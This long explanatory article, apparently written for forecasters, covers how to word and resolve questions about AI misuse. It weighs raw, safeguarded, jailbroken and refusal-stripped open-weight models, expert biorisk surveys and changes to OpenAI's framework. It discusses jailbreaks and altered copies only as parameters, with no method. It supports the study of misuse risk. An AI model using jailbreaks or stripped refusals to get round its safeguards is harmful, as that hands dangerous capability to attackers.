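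The example also assumes that someone tests every model at once and publishes the result the same day. If publication takes two months, the probabilities fall to 44% for the raw model, 9% for the public product, 26% after a jailbreak effort, 29% for an open model and 38% for the combined question.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others at their starting values, with a four-month lag. The lag range runs from Epoch AI's shortest average to the longer estimate from private benchmarks. The other ranges are guesses at how unsure a careful forecaster might be.

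| Input and range | Raw model | Ordinary use | After jailbreak effort | Open-weight | Accessible to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a raw crossing, 30% to 70% | 30–70% | 6–14% | 18–42% | 21–55% | 26–64% |
| Share that shows in ordinary use, 5% to 50% | No effect | 3–25% | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Share within reach of a jailbreak, 30% to 90% | No effect | No effect | 15–45% | No effect | 41–49% |
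| Lag, 3 to 8 months | No effect | No effect | No effect | 41–21% | 46–38% |

If the question names the public product in ordinary use, the developer's filter policy matters most to the forecast. If the question allows a capped jailbreak effort, the share of the raw model's capability that the effort can recover matters slightly more than the chance that the raw model crosses the threshold. That share is also harder to estimate, because red teams report their results in so many different measures.

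For the other three questions, the chance that a raw model crosses the threshold matters most by far. This is true even of the police unit's question, which is about access, because with a four-month lag and a 12-month deadline, attackers get most of what the raw models can do. A forecaster who spends a week studying jailbreaks will move the answer by only a few percentage points.

The order of the forecasts changes with the deadline. At the same rate of crossing the threshold, the six-month forecast is 29% for the raw model, 18% after a jailbreak effort and 11% for an open model. Over 24 months, the figures are 75%, 45% and 69%. The jailbreak and open-model forecasts are equal at a little under nine months. With a shorter deadline, a "yes" is more likely to come through a jailbreak, and with a longer one, through an open release.

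### If open releases stop or jailbreaks become rare

Developers could stop publishing weights, or safeguards could improve so much that capped jailbreak efforts almost always fail. Even then, if one in five crossings shows in ordinary use, testers could reach at least 20% of crossings without a jailbreak.

| Scenario | After jailbreak effort | Open-weight | Accessible to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
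| Starting values, four-month lag | 30% | 37% | 45% |
| Open releases stop when the question opens | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Open releases stop after six months | 30% | 11% | 34% |
| Jailbreaks become rare | 10% | 37% | 40% |
| Open releases stop and jailbreaks become rare | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Stopping open releases lowers the combined answer by 15 points and making jailbreaks rare lowers it by five, but doing both lowers it by 35, because closing only one route leaves the other open. The 0% also assumes that nobody gets an existing open model over the threshold with further training or better tools. That assumption is less safe the closer existing models already are to the threshold.

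The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute did not count the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models.

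Those figures are at best a rough upper limit. A restriction on one closed model would satisfy the panel's question without affecting open releases, and many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese developers outside the three jurisdictions. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to a complete halt on the opening day would lower the open-weight answer from 37% to 33% and the combined answer from 45% to 43%.

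### A survey that named no model state

So far the example covers only whether attackers can reach a capability, not how much that access raises the chance of a disaster. For biology, the best-known estimates of that increase come from a survey the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises the answers of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached a stated capability by early 2026. The institute collected the answers between December 2024 and February 2025, according to TIME.

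The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and it rose similarly for some of the other capabilities.

The institute describes the superforecasters' results as similar, but *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's blog post that cites the study, reports a much smaller rise for them on the virology condition, from 0.38% to 0.7%. The two groups were closer on a scenario in which AI helped novices with laboratory work, attack planning and obtaining DNA all at once, with a median of 2.3% for the experts and 3% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters may have put less trust in a benchmark than in evidence that people had succeeded with a model's help.

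The sample is a reason for caution. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the institute invited about 1,500 experts and only 3% finished. The institute had told them to expect five to 15 hours of work. People who give that much time to a survey on AI and bioweapons are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, though nobody has measured by how much. The critic concludes that the results should hardly change anyone's mind. That goes a little far, because the change in each person's answer between scenarios is informative even if their starting estimate is too high.

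The 0.3% already includes some chance that AI would reach the capability. A person who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if the condition holds can't consistently give the condition more than a 20% chance (0.3 ÷ 1.5). That limit fits the participants' other answers, in which most did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

SecureBio had been testing models on the same questions and found by April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top team. By the experts' own estimates, the risk was then closer to 1.5%, and TIME reported that pandemics could now be five times more likely. After o3's result, Parry and colleagues questioned a different panel in a survey tied to the laboratory trial, and the median estimate was still 0.3%.

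### What the safeguards did in the survey

The institute also asked how the risk would change if governments and companies responded. The median expert gave a 1.25% risk if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With two measures in place, the risk fell to 0.4%, eliminating about nine tenths of the increase over the baseline. One measure combined closed weights for frontier models with safeguards against jailbreaks. The other legally required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

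The institute's summary reports that fall only for the two measures together, so it doesn't support quoting 0.4% as the effect of model safeguards alone. If neither measure raises the risk, the risk with only model safeguards would be between 0.4% and 1.25%. If the two measures worked independently and each cut the risk by the same proportion, either one alone would leave it at about 0.7%, but the equal split is only a convenient assumption. An expert who thinks that most attackers would have to order DNA would attribute nearly all of the fall to screening.

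The label on the model measure can also mislead. The summary's list of key findings mentions "anti-jailbreaking measures" but omits closed weights, which appear only later in the text. The abstract of the study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, refers to "LLM safeguards". A reader could easily conclude that better filters on commercial products would bring the risk close to the baseline. In the hacking example, rarer jailbreaks alone lowered the accessible probability only from 45% to 40%, and reaching 10% took both changes. The experts' forecast was for a world without open-weight frontier models, which a developer can't bring about by improving its filters.

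As the institute describes them, none of the capability conditions specifies which version of a model it means. The "AI" that matches a team of virologists could be a helpful-only model in a developer's test or a product that any customer can use. The two probably differed little on this test when the institute ran the survey, but the difference is large now that Anthropic's public model blocks virology. The scenario in which AI enables half of non-experts implies that they have access to it, and the later fall in the forecast implies that participants were picturing models with weak safeguards or none. The 1.25% is therefore closest to a forecast for the version attackers can reach. The 1.5% is harder to place, and experts may have pictured different versions.

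Question writers could already avoid this problem. *AI and Biological Risk* lists a forecasting question from the same year that asked whether OpenAI would report a "pre-mitigation score" of High or above for a model. The term "pre-mitigation" specifies the raw version.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, also states the condition. He estimates the annual chance that an individual or very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. If AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make influenza virus and also helped with attack plans, he expects that chance to rise from 0.15% to 1.0% "absent further mitigations". His 90% range for the higher figure is 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. His figures can't be compared directly with the survey's because they leave out larger groups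 and laboratory accidents. But the wording makes clear that the 1.0% does not describe a model behind working safeguards.

A forecaster who wants to use the survey's 1.5% can make the access explicit. Take 0.3% as the risk if attackers can't use the capability and 1.5% as the risk if they can. Borrow the access figures from the hacking example, where 45 of the 50 crossings were accessible by the deadline, or 90%. The risk once a raw model has crossed is then

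0.3% + 0.9 × 1.2% ≈ 1.4%.

If open releases have stopped and jailbreaks are rare, only 10 of the 50 crossings are accessible, and the same calculation gives about 0.5%. A forecaster who took "AI matches the virologists" to describe the raw model and forecast 1.5% would then overestimate the risk almost threefold.

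## Writing the criterion and resolving disputed cases

A forecaster who uses the survey's 1.5% can assume a model state where none is given, but a judge who does the same may be choosing the answer. Several published questions on AI misuse don't name the state, so the judge has to assume one. Another set of questions named the state but still had problems, because OpenAI rewrote the document they relied on.

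### Which state published questions name

Between November 2024 and January 2025, the website AI Digest surveyed 421 people on how far AI would get by the end of 2025. Four of its questions, listed in *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), were about the risk ratings OpenAI gave its own models. One asked whether OpenAI would report a system "as having a pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). The others asked the same about cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. "Pre-mitigation" means before safeguards, so all four named the raw model. Metaculus asked its forecasters the CBRN question in the same words in *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024).

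In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about the likelihood of "a smaller-scale AI harm event" and about financial losses from cybercrime. As the institute describes them, neither question specifies a model state. The cybercrime question doesn't need one, because it counts the money lost whatever tools the thieves used. But if the harm question resolved "yes", a reader wouldn't know whether better filters could have prevented the event.

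A question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about an "AI-enabled cyber attack" on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. It named the 19 countries that counted and gave examples of some that didn't, but its description of the attack was much less precise. By itself, "AI-enabled cyber attack" covers attacks that use a public AI product, a jailbroken one, an altered open model or software that the attackers built themselves.

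Wording that works for one subject can also fail in another. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026*, a question about AI research skill, accepts any system that works "within realistic deployment constraints". Refusals rarely matter when measuring research skill, but in a misuse question the phrase would cause disputes. One judge could exclude a helpful-only model because no company deploys it, while another could accept it, reading the phrase as a limit on cost and tools.

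### When the source changes

The four AI Digest questions used OpenAI's rating system as their source. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company would run the same tests on versions of each model with and without safeguards, rate each version Low, Medium, High or Critical, and record both ratings on a Scorecard.

Neither rating matched a model state exactly. OpenAI planned to include versions fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse in the pre-mitigation rating, so "pre-mitigation" meant a fully elicited model, not just one that answered everything. Limiting a model to trusted parties could count as a safeguard, so a post-mitigation "Medium" could describe a model that the public couldn't use. Because OpenAI had barred itself from releasing anything above Medium after safeguards, a question about a released model's post-mitigation rating was mostly a forecast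 of whether the company would keep its own rule.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the pair of ratings. Capabilities Reports replaced the Scorecard, separate Safeguards Reports would cover the protections, and only the High and Critical levels remained (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The AI Digest questions still had more than eight months to run.

Two of the four questions had already resolved yes, because OpenAI had rated Deep Research Medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium for autonomy. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that the CBRN and persuasion questions would resolve as ambiguous. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest after the year ended, lists the CBRN question as a yes and only the persuasion question as void.

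The disagreement affects forecasters' scores. The median respondent gave the CBRN question 30%. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, that forecast receives a penalty of 0.49 if the answer is yes, 0.09 if it is no, and none if the judge voids the question. A forecaster could have judged the technology well and still scored badly because of how the judge handled a policy revision.

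Whether "yes" was right depends on how far the new High matches the old one.

| | High for CBRN, 2023 | High for biology and chemistry, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help for experts | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat | Not included; Critical covers highly dangerous novel threats |
| Help for novices | Enables anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a CBRN threat | Enables anyone with a basic technical background to create a known biological or chemical threat |
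| Point of comparison | Existing resources such as textbooks and search engines | Tools available in 2021 |
| Version tested | Includes versions fine-tuned for the type of misuse | A version that almost never refuses, with fine-tuning if OpenAI will release the weights |

The "yes" is defensible because a model that meets the new definition would almost certainly meet the novice half of the old one. The new definition's fixed 2021 baseline leaves a small gap, since a model could offer much more than the tools of 2021 but little more than the resources people had by 2025. However, a "not High" rating under the new framework couldn't have settled the question as a "no", because a model that helps experts develop new threats but does little for novices could have been High in 2023 and below High in 2025.

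A judge who relied on OpenAI's own list of changes to its Preparedness Framework would have missed that fine-tuning now depends on how much access attackers are likely to have. The list describes the new approach to elicitation only as providing more detail. Mowshowitz warns in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the list is incomplete, so judges should compare the full texts.

The CBRN question could have survived the revision with wording like this:

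> The question resolves yes if, by 31 December 2025, OpenAI publishes a statement that a model without safeguards is High or Critical for CBRN, or that it is treating a model as High or Critical as a precaution. "High" and "Critical" have the meanings in the framework of 18 December 2023, quoted below. If OpenAI replaces the framework, a level in the new framework counts if a model that meets its definition would also meet a quoted definition. The judge will publish that comparison within 30 days of the change. If OpenAI stops rating CBRN before any model qualifies, the question is void.

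With this wording, the CBRN question would have resolved yes by August 2025, when OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, if the judge accepted the small gap in the baseline. The persuasion question would have been void. The writers could have seen the need for such a clause in December 2024, because OpenAI had described the 2023 framework as a living document and its thresholds as speculative. In the 2025 version, OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year, so anyone writing a question that runs longer than a year should expect a revision.

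### A full criterion, clause by clause

The hacking benchmark with the 80% threshold, invented for the comparison of four wordings, is useful again here. A weak question about it might read: "Will an AI model that is available to attackers score 80% on the benchmark by the end of 2027?" It has a test, a threshold and a deadline, and it even mentions attackers. Almost every other word could lead to a dispute. A repaired version is much longer:

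> Will an AI model that attackers can reach score at least 80% on the benchmark by 31 December 2027? The score must come from an open-weight model or from a public product with all its safeguards on, jailbroken or not. A public product is one that any adult can use within a day of signing up, on standard terms and without vetting. Versions for vetted users or partners do not count. A jailbroken product counts if the testers used ordinary accounts and no more than 100 person-hours and $10,000 in computing on jailbreaks. An altered open-weight model counts if the alterations cost no more than $100,000 in computing. The model must have had web access and the software that the tasks normally require. A task counts as solved if the model solved it in any of ten attempts. A refused attempt is a failed attempt, and if the product passes a task to another model, that model's answer counts. The test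 must have taken place in 2027, using the benchmark's tasks as they stood on 1 January 2027. The developer, the UK AI Security Institute or CAISI must have published the score, the version tested, the safeguards in force and the date of the test by 31 March 2028. If no qualifying score reaches 80%, the question resolves no if at least one such score is for a model released after June 2027, and is void if not.

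Replacing the clauses on state, access, altered copies and jailbreaks with "any version of any model, on sale or not" turns this question into the ministry's early-warning question. The other five clauses can stay, so the two questions are easy to write as a linked pair.

The state clause describes the state of the model the tester used instead of relying on a label, because labels such as "low-refusal" are vague and some are wrong. Bowen and colleagues point out that in Meta's CyberSecEval 3, a set of cyber tests, models described as running "without guardrails" still refused requests.

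The elicitation clause allows ten attempts because a hacker can usually tell when an exploit has worked. In AI Digest's survey, Binksmith and colleagues used different rules for different tests, for a similar reason. They rejected o3's reported 71.7% on a software test because it was the best of five attempts, and an engineer fixing a real fault can't check each attempt against the hidden answers. On a set of machine-learning problems, they accepted the best of 128 attempts because the whole run still cost less than paying a human expert.

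The reporting clause names the organisations whose scores count because different testers get different results from the same model. OpenAI's tests gave o3 about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while the highest score in Epoch AI's tests was about 18.7%. A question with a 20% threshold would have resolved yes on OpenAI's figure and no on Epoch AI's. The repaired criterion would accept a developer's figure but not one from Epoch AI, which isn't on its list. If the listed organisations disagree, one qualifying score of at least 80% is enough. A judge can also accept a statement that a model scored "above 80%" without the exact number, since Bowen and colleagues regard reporting by threshold as the least that companies should publish.

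A criterion has to state the rules on refusals, access and jailbreak effort (explained in earlier sections) together because they interact. Without the refusal rule, for instance, a team could spend 100 hours on a jailbreak that unlocks a tenth of the tasks, exclude the rest as refusals and report a score of 90%.

The clause on altered copies matters because such copies are common. Peter Garraghan of the security company Mindgard told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 results for a common name for such copies. Many may be duplicates or work badly, so the count is a poor measure of risk, but it suggests that a criterion limited to the original release would test a version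 that a determined attacker has little reason to use.

The date clause fixes the tasks as well as the deadline. OSWorld, which tests how well a model uses a computer, changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and a tenth of them rely on live web data, so scores from different months are hard to compare. AI Digest avoided this problem with the hacking test Cybench by tying its question to the 40 tasks published in August 2024. Manifold's question instead uses whichever set OpenAI reports most recently. It can therefore still be resolved if OpenAI retires the old set, but its 80% threshold becomes harder to reach if the new set is harder.

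The writer should also check scores on the day the question opens. AI Digest told its respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, then later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. A question asking whether any model would reach 40% would have been settled before anyone forecast it.

### When nobody publishes a score

The clause on missing evidence considerably affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some reachable model can score 80%. The chance that someone publishes a qualifying test is 80% if such a model exists and 60% if none does, because disappointing results attract less interest.

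| Publication pattern (values invented) | Missing evidence counts as no | Missing evidence voids the question |
|---|---|---|
| 80% if a model can pass, 60% if none can | 40% | 57% |
| 50% if a model can pass, 80% if none can | 25% | 38% |

In the first row, the forecast with a void rule is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.30). In the second, developers hide dangerous results, and both forecasts fall well below the 50% the forecaster believes. Voiding the question doesn't remove the effect of publication, though many question writers seem to assume it does. The questions that aren't voided are still a skewed sample.

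Many of AI Digest's respondents wrongly expected companies to be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. Epoch AI suggests that this was one reason their median forecast for Cybench was 62%, while the best score was 82%. One test over one year is weak evidence, and companies may have become more cautious since. The simplest remedy is to ask a second question, "Will anyone publish a qualifying score?" Multiplying its forecast by the forecast for the version that is voided if no one publishes such a score gives the chance of a published "yes". The second question also shows readers how much of the uncertainty is about publication.

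The repaired criterion requires a qualifying score for a model released after June 2027 because the question covers every model. Without that condition, one test of an old, weak model in January would be enough to resolve the question as "no".

### A developer declares a level as a precaution

Suppose that in October 2027 a developer announces that it is treating its new public model as Critical for cybersecurity, but nobody publishes a score of 80%. The repaired question stays open because only scores count. The announcement may reflect a test result, but it may also reflect that the developer had too little time to rule out the Critical level.

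If a question does depend on a declaration, the judge should read the developer's own words, because other accounts can describe the decision differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* says the company "decided to treat" the model as High in biology and chemistry, as it had with ChatGPT Agent. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* reports that OpenAI had been unable to rule out that the two models could help people create biological weapons. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes OpenAI as "classifying" ChatGPT Agent as High. A judge relying on NTI's account could conclude that OpenAI had made a firm finding.

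New safeguards don't prove that a model has crossed a threshold either. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross one, even without a formal decision. Its automated tests have their own thresholds, but crossing one of those indicates only that a model may have reached a capability level. An internal group then weighs all the evidence and can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the framework's threshold, or ask for more research. A question that depends on a formal determination should therefore wait for OpenAI to publish the group's conclusion.

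### A score appears without its model state

A developer reports in a launch post that its new model scored 84% on the benchmark, but doesn't mention safeguards. The score doesn't yet count for the repaired question, because it could come from a helpful-only model that no customer can use. It doesn't yet count for the ministry's question either, because that question keeps the reporting clause, which requires the report to state the version tested and the safeguards in force. The ministry's question accepts any version of the model, so its writer could reasonably drop that requirement.

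Developers often report cyber scores for a version with safeguards off, so the scores in a launch post may not be for the product on sale. The judge should ask the developer which version it tested, publish the request, and allow 30 days for an answer. If the developer doesn't reply, the score doesn't count.

Published scores can also omit the model's name. In 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, published findings on four leading models without naming them. Bowen and colleagues note that the institute tested models with their safeguards on. Such a result could settle a question about "any public product" if the institute confirmed that all four were on general sale, but not a question about a particular company.

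### An outside tester had the classifiers off

The UK AI Security Institute reports 83% for a pre-release model with the developer's filters disabled. Although the institute is on the list of approved reporters, this result counts only for the ministry's question, not the repaired one, because attackers will face the filters.

The judge shouldn't try to estimate what the score would have been with the filters on. Testers sometimes do the reverse and correct for refusals. SecureBio found that one pre-release model matched frontier models on one of its tests after correcting for how often each refused, though the model's high refusal rate limited further analysis. That correction helps estimate what the raw model knows, but an attacker using the product would still get the refusals.

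A related problem arises if the developer changes the product between the institute's jailbreaks and launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute couldn't check the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said its outside red teams had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. A judge with only those two accounts can't tell whether the institute's earlier attacks would have worked on the version customers got. The repaired criterion would require someone to repeat the attack on the released product, and the result would count whether or not OpenAI agreed with it.

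### Only a modified open-weight copy passes

An open model scores 62% as released. A research group spends $40,000 training it further on hacking tasks. The UK institute measures the altered copy at 81%, so the repaired question resolves yes.

The developer might object that its model failed the test and that the research group created the dangerous version. That is a fair point about responsibility, but the question is about what attackers can reach, and a funded group could do what the researchers did. The case for a yes is weaker on skill, because the $40,000 covers only computing, and the researchers' experience and training data may have cost far more to build up. A question writer who cares about novices should count only altered copies that anyone can download, which would change the answer here to no unless the researchers published theirs.

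The answer could change if the only evidence were an anonymous uploader's claim of 81%, because that score wouldn't count until an approved organisation repeated the test. It could also change if the original release had scored 62% because it refused a quarter of the tasks, since a copy that merely stopped refusing might then pass at almost no cost. The published report should therefore give both versions' refusal rates, so that forecasters can tell whether the alteration added skill or removed refusals.

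### Someone reports misuse of a public product

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude in an espionage campaign. In September 2026 it reported that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", as CBS News put it. Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Neither disclosure would settle the repaired question, which resolves on a test score.

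Such reports are still good evidence about access, because they show that people with harmful aims reached the product and used it long enough to worry its developer. One confirmed case is enough to resolve a question about whether attackers use public products at all.

Records of real misuse don't show how much the model helped, because nobody observes what the same people would have achieved without it. Suppose a developer finds that its model did 90 of the 100 hours of work in an intrusion. If the group's own staff could have done the same work in 120 hours, the model saved time but barely changed the chance of success. If nobody in the group could have done it, the model may have made the attack possible. The developer's logs could look the same in both cases. People who run espionage campaigns probably had hacking skills before they had Claude, so their success would also be a poor guide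 to what a novice could do.

The biological report is even further from measuring uplift. "Could support" describes what the requests might have been useful for. It doesn't establish that the answers were correct, that anyone used them in a laboratory, or that the work would have succeeded.

A forecaster can estimate how much an incident should change a belief about uplift. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 30% belief that a product at least doubles attackers' chance of success. People try to misuse popular products whether or not the products help much, so a report of misuse might have a 60% chance of appearing if that belief is true and a 50% chance if it is false. After a report, the belief rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.35), or 34%. These numbers are invented, but the change stays small as long as a report is nearly as likely either way. A report that investigators had found a working weapon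 and that the suspect had no relevant training would justify a much larger change.

The public record of incidents is also skewed toward closed models. Anthropic could find the September cases partly because Claude runs on systems that the company controls. Nobody can monitor an open model on a private computer in the same way. Suppose 40 people misuse closed models and 60 misuse open ones, and investigators detect half of the closed-model cases and 5% of the open-model cases. The public record would then contain 20 closed-model cases and three open-model cases, so closed models would account for 87% of reported misuse but only 40% of actual misuse. The answer to a question such as "Will most reported AI misuse in 2027 involve closed models?" would therefore depend mainly on which misuse investigators can detect.

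The bans can support opposite conclusions about safeguards. The insurer might count the September report as a failure, because the product gave help it should have refused, or as a success, because the company caught the users. A criterion about safeguards has to specify which it is. A question about access could read:

> This question resolves yes if, by 31 December 2027, a developer, a court or a government agency reports that a public AI product gave help that its rules forbid to a person preparing a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The report must name the product and confirm that its safeguards were on. A yes does not mean that the help made the attack more likely to succeed.

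### Predictions about a real attack

Some researchers now make predictions about the attacks themselves. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

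A prediction about a real attack needs a model state as much as a question about a benchmark does. Take an invented example: "The first major AI-enabled chemical attack will involve a leading company's chatbot." Attackers who used the company's ordinary product, a jailbroken version of it or an altered copy of its open-weight model could all make this come true, and each would call for a different response. "Major", "AI-enabled" and "involve" are also vague. A repaired version could read:

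> This prediction covers the first chemical attack that kills at least ten people and in which a court or official inquiry finds that the attackers used an AI model to prepare. The findings will identify a public product, with its developer's safeguards on, as one of the models used. A jailbroken product counts, but an altered open-weight model does not. If no court or inquiry identifies the models within three years of the attack, the prediction is void.

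The wording allows for several models because attackers may switch when one refuses. It can't fully correct for the limits on what investigators can find. A company can search its records for a suspect's account, but an open model on a laptop may leave no trace if the attacker destroys the machine. Cases involving only open models are therefore more likely to end up void, so a forecaster should expect this prediction to come true somewhat more often than attackers actually rely on public products.
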